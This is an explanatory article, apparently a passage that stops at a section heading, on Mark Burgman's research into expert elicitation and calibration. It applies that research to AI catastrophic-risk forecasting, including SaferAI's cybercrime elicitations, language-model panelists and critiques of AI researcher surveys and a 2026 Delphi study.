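# Mark Burgman's research on expert judgement and what it implies for forecasting AI catastrophic risk

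## What Burgman found when he tested experts

In risk analysis, expert judgement means a specialist's estimate, used where measurements are missing. Governments rely on it to guess how fast a disease will spread or how many animals of a rare species remain. AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Forecasts of this risk rely almost entirely on expert judgement, because no such catastrophe has happened.

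Mark Burgman is an Australian ecologist and risk analyst who directed a biosecurity risk centre at the University of Melbourne and now works at Imperial College London. Cascade's *Professor Mark Burgman*, a profile in his own words, lists the "elicitation, aggregation and verification of expert judgements" as one of his two main subjects. Unusually, he verifies experts' judgements by asking them questions with checkable answers and comparing their responses with those answers. He also helped to develop the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate again, and the organisers then average the results. He appears to have published nothing on catastrophic risk from AI, so any lesson for AI drawn from his experiments is an inference and not his stated view.

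### What counts as a good estimate

Burgman and his collaborators usually ask experts for a best guess and an interval around it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy as how close the best guess is to the truth, informativeness as how narrow the interval is, and calibration as how well stated confidence matches results. If an expert gives 80% intervals, eight in ten should contain the truth. If fewer do, the expert is overconfident.

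Suppose two ecologists predict how many turtles will strand on a coast next year, and the true number is 120. The first predicts 110, with an 80% interval of 100 to 115. The second predicts 150, with an interval of 80 to 250. The first is more accurate (off by 10 instead of 30), and her much narrower interval is more informative, but it misses the true number. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, since 80% intervals should miss one time in five. If over ten questions her intervals capture the truth five times and his capture it eight times, he is well calibrated and she is overconfident. Anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide intervals, so calibration means little unless informativeness is also measured.

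### Reputation and accuracy

People who commission expert advice tend to look for long experience, publications and the respect of colleagues. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) called the belief behind this habit the social expectation hypothesis and tested it on 123 people working in the life sciences. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with groups of 13 to 25 that mixed relative novices and people with decades of experience.

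Participants first briefly described their training and work. Each then privately rated themselves and each of the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The average rating a person received from the others was the measure of their status. Participants then answered five to ten factual questions that the organisers had drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. They answered alone, saw the whole group's answers on a chart, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and answered alone a second time.

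Because the questions had answers on different scales, the researchers first rescaled each one so that the lowest value among the group's answers and the truth became 0 and the highest became 1. If *x* is the rescaled truth and *r* the rescaled best guess, the error on a question is |log₁₀((*x* + 1)/(*r* + 1))|, and a person's score is their average error over all questions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so a single wild guess cannot dominate the average.

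Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 across the workshops, and the agreement held even among strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience in every workshop. Their relation to accuracy was much weaker:

| Workshop subject | People scored | Before discussion | After discussion |
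|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

These are correlations between peer rating and error, so a negative number means that higher-status people came closer to the truth. None of the twelve is statistically significant, but status may still carry some information about accuracy, since nine of them are negative and the groups were small. With 20 people, a correlation must reach roughly 0.44 in size to pass the usual 5% test, and the risk analysts' second-round figure fell just short of that. The average across workshops, weighted by group size, is about −0.18 in each round, which would mean that status accounts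 for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Five to ten questions also give only a noisy measure of each person's accuracy, and such noise pushes correlations towards zero.

Burgman has sometimes overstated this finding. In an interview for *When experts get it spectacularly wrong* (Holland, 2015), he called the standard markers of expertise "no guide" to a person's ability to judge an unknown fact. "An unreliable guide" would be fairer. The difference matters little when choosing whom to consult, since a 3% edge is a poor reason to prefer a professor to a junior colleague.

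His alternative is to test people. Every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but no one could identify that person from peer ratings. Burgman told Holland that past performance on similar questions is the useful guide. He based this partly on a forecasting experiment with US intelligence in which his team took part. Researchers likewise select superforecasters, who are generalists, for their high accuracy on questions that have already resolved.

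### What groups and discussion add

In all six workshops, participants' average accuracy improved after discussion. The group's average answer then did about as well as its most respected member or better, except in the risk analysis workshop, where that person narrowly beat the group. Among the frog ecologists, higher-status people did slightly worse than the rest before discussion but better afterwards, because several of the most experienced improved a great deal once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. They may have had the knowledge all along but misread the questions.

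Hemming, Burgman and colleagues later ran the full IDEA protocol on real forecasts. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgements over repeated rounds with feedback in between. Delphi exercises often aim for consensus, but IDEA does not ask for it. The team wrote 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, including coral bleaching, water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Only 13 could be scored, because the agency that counted turtle strandings changed its methods midway. Seventy-six participants answered the first round and were split at random into eight groups; 58 completed the second. The exercise took about five weeks and was run by teleconference and email.

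On the same error scale as in 2011, the median individual's score fell from 0.042 in the first round to 0.035 in the second, and the median group's fell from 0.032 to 0.027. The groups' median calibration rose from 0.69 to 0.77, against a target of 0.80. With 13 questions, that means capturing only one more true value, ten instead of nine. But the groups' intervals did not widen, so the improvement did not come from vaguer estimates.

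Groups do better than individuals largely because some people guess high and others low, so their errors cancel in the average. Adding more people doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Hemming and colleagues found that pooling all 58 participants did no better than a typical group of five to nine.

It is harder to say how much the discussion itself contributed, because the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion. Some of the gain clearly came from fixing misunderstandings. One participant first estimated the average density of crown-of-thorns starfish at 60 per two-minute survey tow, then corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. When individuals changed a best guess, they moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but the group averages did so only slightly more than half the time.

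Neither years of experience nor self-rating predicted accuracy on the reef questions, and peers had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. The only clear demographic difference was between men and women. Women's 80% intervals contained the true value about 81% of the time and men's 61%, though the women's intervals were somewhat wider. Yet when participants nominated experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. Hemming and colleagues had no figures on the share of women in the field, so they could not say whether the nominations reflected bias.

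A different observation in the study matters more for unprecedented events. Some participants seem to have extended past data in a straight line and adjusted the result only a little. That worked reasonably well for a reef with years of monitoring data, but Hemming and colleagues warned that it raises doubts about expert judgement when conditions differ sharply from the record.

### Reducing overconfidence

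The reef questions used a four-step format that Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, including Burgman, had tested in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). The older three-point format fixes the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%, and asks the expert for a matching lower limit, upper limit and best guess. The four-step format asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and only then how confident the expert is that the interval contains the truth. Analysts can afterwards stretch or shrink everyone's intervals to a common confidence level.

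In two studies, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across all three, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues considered this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the comparison is loose because the earlier experiments involved different people and different questions.

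The second and third studies allowed a comparison of the two formats. The four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 (almost no effect) to 1.18 (a very large one). The four-step version probably helps, but how much is uncertain, and experts who used it were still overconfident.

This evidence also doesn't apply directly to most questions about AI catastrophe, because the 2010 studies concerned quantities, whereas AI surveys often ask for the probability of a single event. The event either happens or it doesn't, so nobody can check whether an interval such as 2% to 10% contained the outcome. Burgman treats the two cases differently, recommending four questions for quantities and three for probabilities in *Dealing with individual experts*, a chapter of his 2015 book on expert advice.

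### Tests on other kinds of forecast

Burgman's group has also tested how well people judge the probability of single events, first with geopolitical questions in the US intelligence experiment and later in a study of scientific replication. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to assess 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences. They worked in five groups under the IDEA protocol and estimated the probability that a repeat of each study would find a significant effect in the same direction. Their average estimate fell on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%).

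Discussion improved accuracy here too. Of 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and the rest did not change. The average Brier score fell by 0.03. (The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0; a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.) Education, publications and career stage did not predict accuracy. Statistical knowledge and experience of pre-registration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data) showed some relation to accuracy, but the analyses were exploratory and covered only 25 people, so this is little more than a lead for further research.

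The test was also easier than a true forecast because the repeat studies had already appeared, and a few written comments hinted that a participant might know the result. Success in one science also does not guarantee success in another. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on preclinical cancer research in which experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five repeat studies succeeded.

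Long-range checks are rare. In *Evaluating a structured expert elicitation approach for adaptive conservation management*, which Burgman did not co-author, Mayfield, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2026) revisited six management plans for threatened species in New South Wales. Five years earlier, experts had used a structured procedure to predict how each species would respond to management. The outcome closely matched the prediction in three cases. In the other three, unanticipated new threats and unexpected responses to the interventions may have caused the difference. Six cases are too few to yield a success rate. Still, better question formats do little to prevent experts from overlooking a threat, and five years is short compared with the horizons common in AI risk forecasting.

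### Why experts err, and when they do well

In *Trusting Judgements*, his 2015 book for officials who rely on experts, Burgman attributes much of experts' error to ordinary psychology. His headings include psychological biases, overconfidence, motivational biases, and the effects of culture and gender. Several of his collaborators describe the main biases in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022). Their starkest example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. In a classic experiment, people watched a rigged roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations member countries that are in Africa. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. People also overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind and look for evidence that confirms what they already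 believe.

Burgman and the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland argued in *Nature* in 2015 that experts' values, mood and personal stake in a decision also affect their estimates. According to *Experts Only*, the University of Cambridge's account of the article, they recommended that experts supply and assess evidence but let others advise on what to do, because such advice assumes that the expert and the decision-maker want the same things. The warning applies readily to AI, where many of the best-informed people work for companies that build the systems or for organisations that campaign about their dangers.

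In *What leads experts astray?*, Burgman (2015) writes that reputation and track record are a useful guide for skills that people learn by repetition, such as surgery. For estimates of unknown quantities in unpredictable settings, he writes, you might often do as well to "draw names out of a hat".

Whether experts' judgement improves with experience depends largely on feedback. Burgman and colleagues noted in 2011 that it does improve in fields such as weather forecasting, where feedback is "direct, personal, unambiguous and immediate". A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain under her own name learns the next day whether it rained, and she does this hundreds of times a year.

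Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe by 2100 gets almost no prompt, clear feedback. The answer may not come within the forecaster's working life, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. A year without a catastrophe is ambiguous feedback because it is compatible with both a 1% and a 20% risk over the century. Surveys also commonly publish pooled or anonymous answers, which weakens the personal link between a forecast and its result. Experts can get prompt, clear results on narrower questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported security incidents, but Burgman's experiments provide no evidence on whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

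In *Tips to get the best out of experts*, Burgman (2015) limits his book to well-defined facts, which he calls "relatively simple problems". In 2011, he and his colleagues recommended that organisers test their experts on the kinds of question they will have to answer. For AI catastrophe, no one has a stock of such questions with known answers.

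## How to run an IDEA elicitation on an AI risk

Researchers have begun to apply the IDEA protocol to criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, an AI risk that leaves more evidence than catastrophe does. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on measuring AI risk, has run two such studies. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much an AI model would raise a criminal group's chance of creating and deploying working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put that chance at 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken seven minutes on the easiest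 task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered a whole ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Expected yearly loss is the number of criminal groups multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Splitting the chance of success into steps gave ten factors in all. Experts estimated these factors at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to provide.

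### Writing the question

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise organisers to state the time, place, units and method of measurement in every question, and to have at least two subject specialists, ideally from outside the panel, review the draft questions. A useful test of a question is whether two people who disagree about the answer could later agree on who was right.

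The pilot's question fails that test. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some answered slightly different questions, and Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' responses after confirming that they had misread the question. More detail would have helped, but no event will ever reveal the true probability.

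Organisers could instead ask experts to predict the result of an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without AI, because that is a question that will resolve. For example, they could ask how many of 20 teams will get a specified piece of malware past a specified defence within two weeks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI team says it hopes to register predictions of such results in advance.

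No experiment can resolve a question about AI catastrophe, so analysts usually break the path to disaster into steps, as the ransomware study did, but then errors multiply. If four factors are each 1.5 times too high, the estimated loss is about five times too high. The factors also influence one another. More criminals will presumably try an attack that succeeds more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave this link out. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues say is rarely justified.

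### Recruiting the panel

Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 participants, though they expect only small gains beyond 6 to 12. Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy, so they mainly require that participants understand the questions. They also look for variety in age, gender, culture, education and specialism.

SaferAI struggled to fill its panels. For the pilot, it invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. For the ransomware study, it approached 43 people and recruited nine. People who accept such an invitation may take the risk more seriously than those who decline, and neither study provides a way to check this.

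People with a stake in the answer are harder to deal with. In contentious cases, Hemming and colleagues recommend a transparent and balanced selection. The pilot's organisers put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups and mixed the public and private sectors in each. But one of the paper's five authors is listed as a participant, which is best avoided when the subject is contested.

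Excluding everyone with a stake would lose too much knowledge. It seems better to have panelists declare their interests and to publish the group estimate with and without each panelist who has one. If the estimate barely changes, the conflict of interest matters little. IDEA's standard code names also make it easier for employees to disagree with their employer's position.

### Setting calibration questions

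Hemming and colleagues also recommend testing experts on questions with checkable answers when nobody can check the answers to the main questions. For AI-assisted cybercrime, the test questions could be about unpublished benchmark results or next month's incident counts.

Murray and colleagues mention no calibration questions in the pilot. For the later work they describe "simple calibration exercises" but no scoring, and they gave every expert equal weight. So there is no evidence on whether these experts are good at this kind of estimate. That is a serious gap, since Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

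Scores also make it possible to weight experts by performance. The best-known scheme is the Classical Model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each calibration question. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least this much from those shares by chance. A separate information score rewards concentrated estimates. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so experts whose narrow intervals miss the truth get little weight.

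Weighting doesn't rule out discussion. Hemming and colleagues cite work by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues on the US intelligence experiment that supports both.

A short test reveals little about an expert's calibration. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 80% intervals will capture five or fewer of ten true values about 3% of the time. In a panel of 20 such experts, there is a 49% chance that at least one will do so and look badly overconfident. An expert whose 80% intervals capture the truth only 60% of the time will still capture eight or more of ten about one time in six. With 50 questions, that expert's chance of reaching 80% drops below 1%, but 50 calibration questions would match the ransomware panel's entire workload. Ten questions may be enough to flag someone who has misunderstood the format, but they are a weak basis for finely graded weights.

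### Taking private estimates

In the first round, experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not one another. They use the four-step format to estimate quantities. For the probability of a single event, they use the three-question version from Burgman's book, which asks for the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best guess. This version omits the confidence question, which would ask experts how confident they are in their own stated uncertainty. The pilot recorded only one number per person per task, so its results don't show how uncertain each expert was.

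Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until after this round, because experts anchor on the numbers they see. The pilot's experts saw the 25% baseline at the start, and on the easiest task all their final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. They may have believed that such a weak model adds almost nothing, or they may have anchored on the baseline. Asking for each expert's own baseline first would help to distinguish these explanations. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answer with every task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

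Experts who use the four-step format choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst must rescale their intervals before comparing them. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the target confidence, then:

lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert estimates the loss from an attack at $10 million to $45 million, with a best guess of $25 million, and is 60% confident in that range. For an 80% interval, *S*/*C* is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound becomes $5 million (25 − 15 × 1.33) and the upper bound becomes $51.7 million (25 + 20 × 1.33).

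The formula can give impossible values for small quantities with a long upper tail. Suppose a second expert gives a low of 0.5 million, a best guess of 2 million, a high of 10 million and 50% confidence. *S*/*C* is 1.6, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 14.8 million, but a loss cannot be negative. Hemming and colleagues would cut the lower bound off at zero, but this expert thought half a million was the lowest plausible loss. Rescaling the logarithms instead gives about 0.2 to 26 million, which has a sensible lower bound and an upper bound almost twice as high. The same change makes little difference for the first expert, whose interval becomes about 7 to 55 million.

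Hemming and colleagues use the linear formula mainly to draw charts for the discussion, and they ask experts to correct any rescaled interval that misrepresents their view. An analyst who then calculates expected losses needs to be more careful, because the upper bounds can dominate the result.

### Discussing and estimating again

Everyone then sees all the answers on a chart. The facilitator picks contrasting ones and asks what could make the true value high or low. The purpose is to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. Hemming and colleagues prefer to discuss outliers rather than delete them. In the reef exercise, the mistaken starfish estimate of 60 had pulled its group's average up to 10.16. After the discussion, the average was 0.32, much closer to the truth. In SaferAI's pilot, one expert also changed their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to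 30% after five minutes of discussion.

Discussion can also pull a group towards one argument. The pilot's two groups saw the same material but came to different views. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought such a model would help only slightly, because real malware development is messier than any isolated puzzle. On the fourth task, Group A's three remaining estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two remaining estimates both ended at 33%. A single group might have settled on either argument and seemed to have reached a consensus, so even a small panel is worth splitting.

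In the pilot, the experts estimated that the leading models of early 2025 raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The second range largely reflects two rival views of what the puzzles measure, and more puzzles would not settle which is right. Murray and colleagues call for more direct evidence, such as uplift studies. They also list the small sample and the short time for deliberation among the pilot's limitations.

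The ransomware panel had far more time to work alone, and its members met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. They disagreed much more about counts and damages than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts and damages grew with the AI's assumed ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider intervals, as one might expect if they accepted that they could be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38.

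Some answers were odd. One expert's value for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. SaferAI's team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Combining the answers

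Suppose five experts put the probability of some AI disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.3% and the median 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts back, which gives about 1.6%. The rules also respond differently when one expert changes an answer:

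| Rule | Original answers | 30% becomes 10% | 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The expert who answered 30% contributes six of the mean's 7.3 percentage points. Using the mean is defensible if each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance of a 30% risk is worth acting on. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer answers are. No experiment has established which rule is most accurate for AI catastrophe, and here the choice changes the result sevenfold. Organisers should pick a rule before they see the answers and publish the individual estimates alongside the result.

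An elicitation also needs a method for combining the experts' intervals. Hemming and colleagues average the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. They acknowledge that two large studies, drawing on a database of 73 expert panels, found this method performs worse than combining full probability distributions. If one expert says 25% to 35% and another says 55% to 65%, averaging the bounds gives 40% to 50%, which is outside both experts' ranges. Combining the distributions preserves both views. SaferAI's later models do this by drawing each simulated outcome from one randomly chosen expert's estimates.

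Neither approach deals well with the rare, enormous losses that catastrophic risk forecasts are about. Murray and colleagues say their method captures experts' uncertainty about the average loss but probably understates the total when a few extreme events account for much of it. They recommend modelling such events separately.

### Using language models as panelists

Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single SaferAI risk model, so human panelists covered only one of the nine attack scenarios. For the others, the team prompted a language model to answer as five cybersecurity specialists. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels like this more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*.

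The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. The panels saw how various AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks and had to predict one hidden score. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, because the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall Cybench scores without seeing the other results.

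Neither SaferAI study reports that its human experts took a comparable test. Still, filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than predicting criminal damage. The panelists' plausible ranges were also poorly calibrated, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the human studies with language models. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The largest gap between models and humans was on a task called "Unbreakable", where the models' estimates were 51–61% and the humans' were 30–39%. Some of the human experts had suspected that this task was slow to solve because it was tedious rather than hard.

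The gap was much wider on the ransomware questions. Given a baseline of 10 criminal groups, the human panel's median estimate for the most capable AI was 30 groups, while GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In SaferAI's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of such quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. An organiser could therefore get a high or a low estimate of total risk just by choosing a different model.

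The panels also lack diversity. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. Five near-copies of one model will tend to make the same errors, so averaging their estimates gains little.

Feedback can lead a panelist to abandon a correct answer. One question sheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay and a 30% payment rate. The question was meant to ask about the first figure, but four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two and started from about $165,000. The remaining Opus panelist answered $575,000, then lowered it to $275,000 after the group summary marked it as an outlier. A good facilitator would have asked why the answers differed and found the ambiguity.

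Lorenz and Fritz found the problem with the question's wording by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, every panelist's first estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000. Running the entire ransomware exercise on GPT-5.1 cost about $11, so organisers can afford to test their wording this way before asking human experts for a month of work.

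## Judging AI risk surveys, Delphi studies and forecasting tournaments

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from surveys, Delphi studies and forecasting tournaments rather than from IDEA panels. The methods differ on several points that mattered in Burgman's experiments:

| | One-off survey | Delphi | IDEA | Superforecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Publications or job | Declared expertise | Grasp of the questions, diversity | Record on resolved questions |
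| Testing | Rare | Rare | Recommended | Continuous |
| Discussion | None | Anonymous written feedback | Open, with a facilitator | Within teams |
| Incentives | Few | Few, sometimes co-authorship | Feedback on own accuracy | Scores, sometimes money |
| Consensus | Not sought | Often sought | Not sought | Not sought |
| Aggregation | Median or mean | Median or mean of last round | Average of second estimates, sometimes weighted | Average weighted towards the best forecasters |

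*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that quantified the risk of human extinction or global collapse. About 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Beard, Rowe and Fox rated Delphi and IDEA above simple surveys for rigour and for handling uncertainty, and recommended them for AI. However, these ratings are informal judgements and don't measure accuracy.

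### The US intelligence tournament

IDEA's main test on event probabilities was a program in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research funding agency, paid rival teams to forecast geopolitical events. Burgman's slides *Risk and expert judgment* list his Australian centre alongside George Mason University in this work. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led a competing team, the Good Judgment Project, which put questions to more than 2,000 people and found that some, the superforecasters, consistently beat both subject specialists and professional intelligence analysts. Beard and colleagues point out that the superforecasters were markedly less successful on questions more than 12 months ahead.

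In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) compared IDEA with an equal-weight average of individual probabilities and with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability. IDEA performed well against both, and weighting people by past performance improved the group estimates further. But some of the results were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects, so it is evidence that IDEA is competitive with these methods but doesn't prove that it is better.

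The experiment also provides little evidence about forecasting catastrophes. The team could score its forecasts because the events either happened or didn't while the programme was running. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which should help with any question, but the experiment did not test whether people can tell a 0.1% risk from a 3% risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

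The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats their survey as the most recent large one of its kind. The organisers ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed the results as forthcoming.

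The answers depended heavily on wording. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, a gap of 69 years makes little sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes it to the extra time economic deployment takes, but Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Both dates had also moved a long way in a year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

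Answers to the extinction questions show a similar problem. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, but 10% for this happening because humans could not control AI. The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. Chance may explain some of the difference, since different people answered the two questions, but a vivid cause can also make an outcome seem more likely.

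Even the 2047 date depends partly on the analysts' judgement. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must then choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

By Burgman's criteria, this is a weak design with a very large sample. The organisers selected people by publications, which did not predict accuracy in his group's studies, and respondents did not discuss the questions, so misreadings stayed in the data. A large sample can't cancel a shared error, and there is some evidence of one here. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, finds that AI researchers have historically expected slower progress than occurred. The 2023 respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by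 2033.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a policy preference, so it can't be scored for accuracy. Burgman and Sutherland's advice to separate experts' evidence from their recommendations applies directly here.

### The 2026 Delphi study

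Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led a much more structured study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous written reasons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as global democratic collapse.

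The experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest averages were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). If organisations took practical, cost-effective measures, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

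Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe is by 2030, and they warn readers not to infer a high figure from the 18 separate ones. The combined chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that a single disaster counted under all 18 headings, the chance would be only 10%. In the published averages, the likeliest risk has a 21.5% chance, so the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than that.

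The overlap is certainly large. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Still, the results are compatible with a chance of at least one such catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to almost 100%, so a government can learn little about its total exposure from the count of 18. Asking each expert one more question, about that overall chance, would have narrowed the range considerably.

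The definition of "catastrophe" is also broader than the word suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year. If experts added up losses over the whole period, damage of $10 billion a year would bring a risk halfway to the threshold without any disaster.

The study does well on some of Burgman's criteria, because the experts answered anonymously, could revise their estimates after seeing other people's reasons, and did not have to agree on the probabilities. It does less well on selecting and testing experts. One recruitment route was a public self-nomination form, and of the 826 people invited through routes the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163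 people rated each risk, but self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy in the reef study. People may also specialise in a risk because it already worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and the panel's lack of a forecasting record.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

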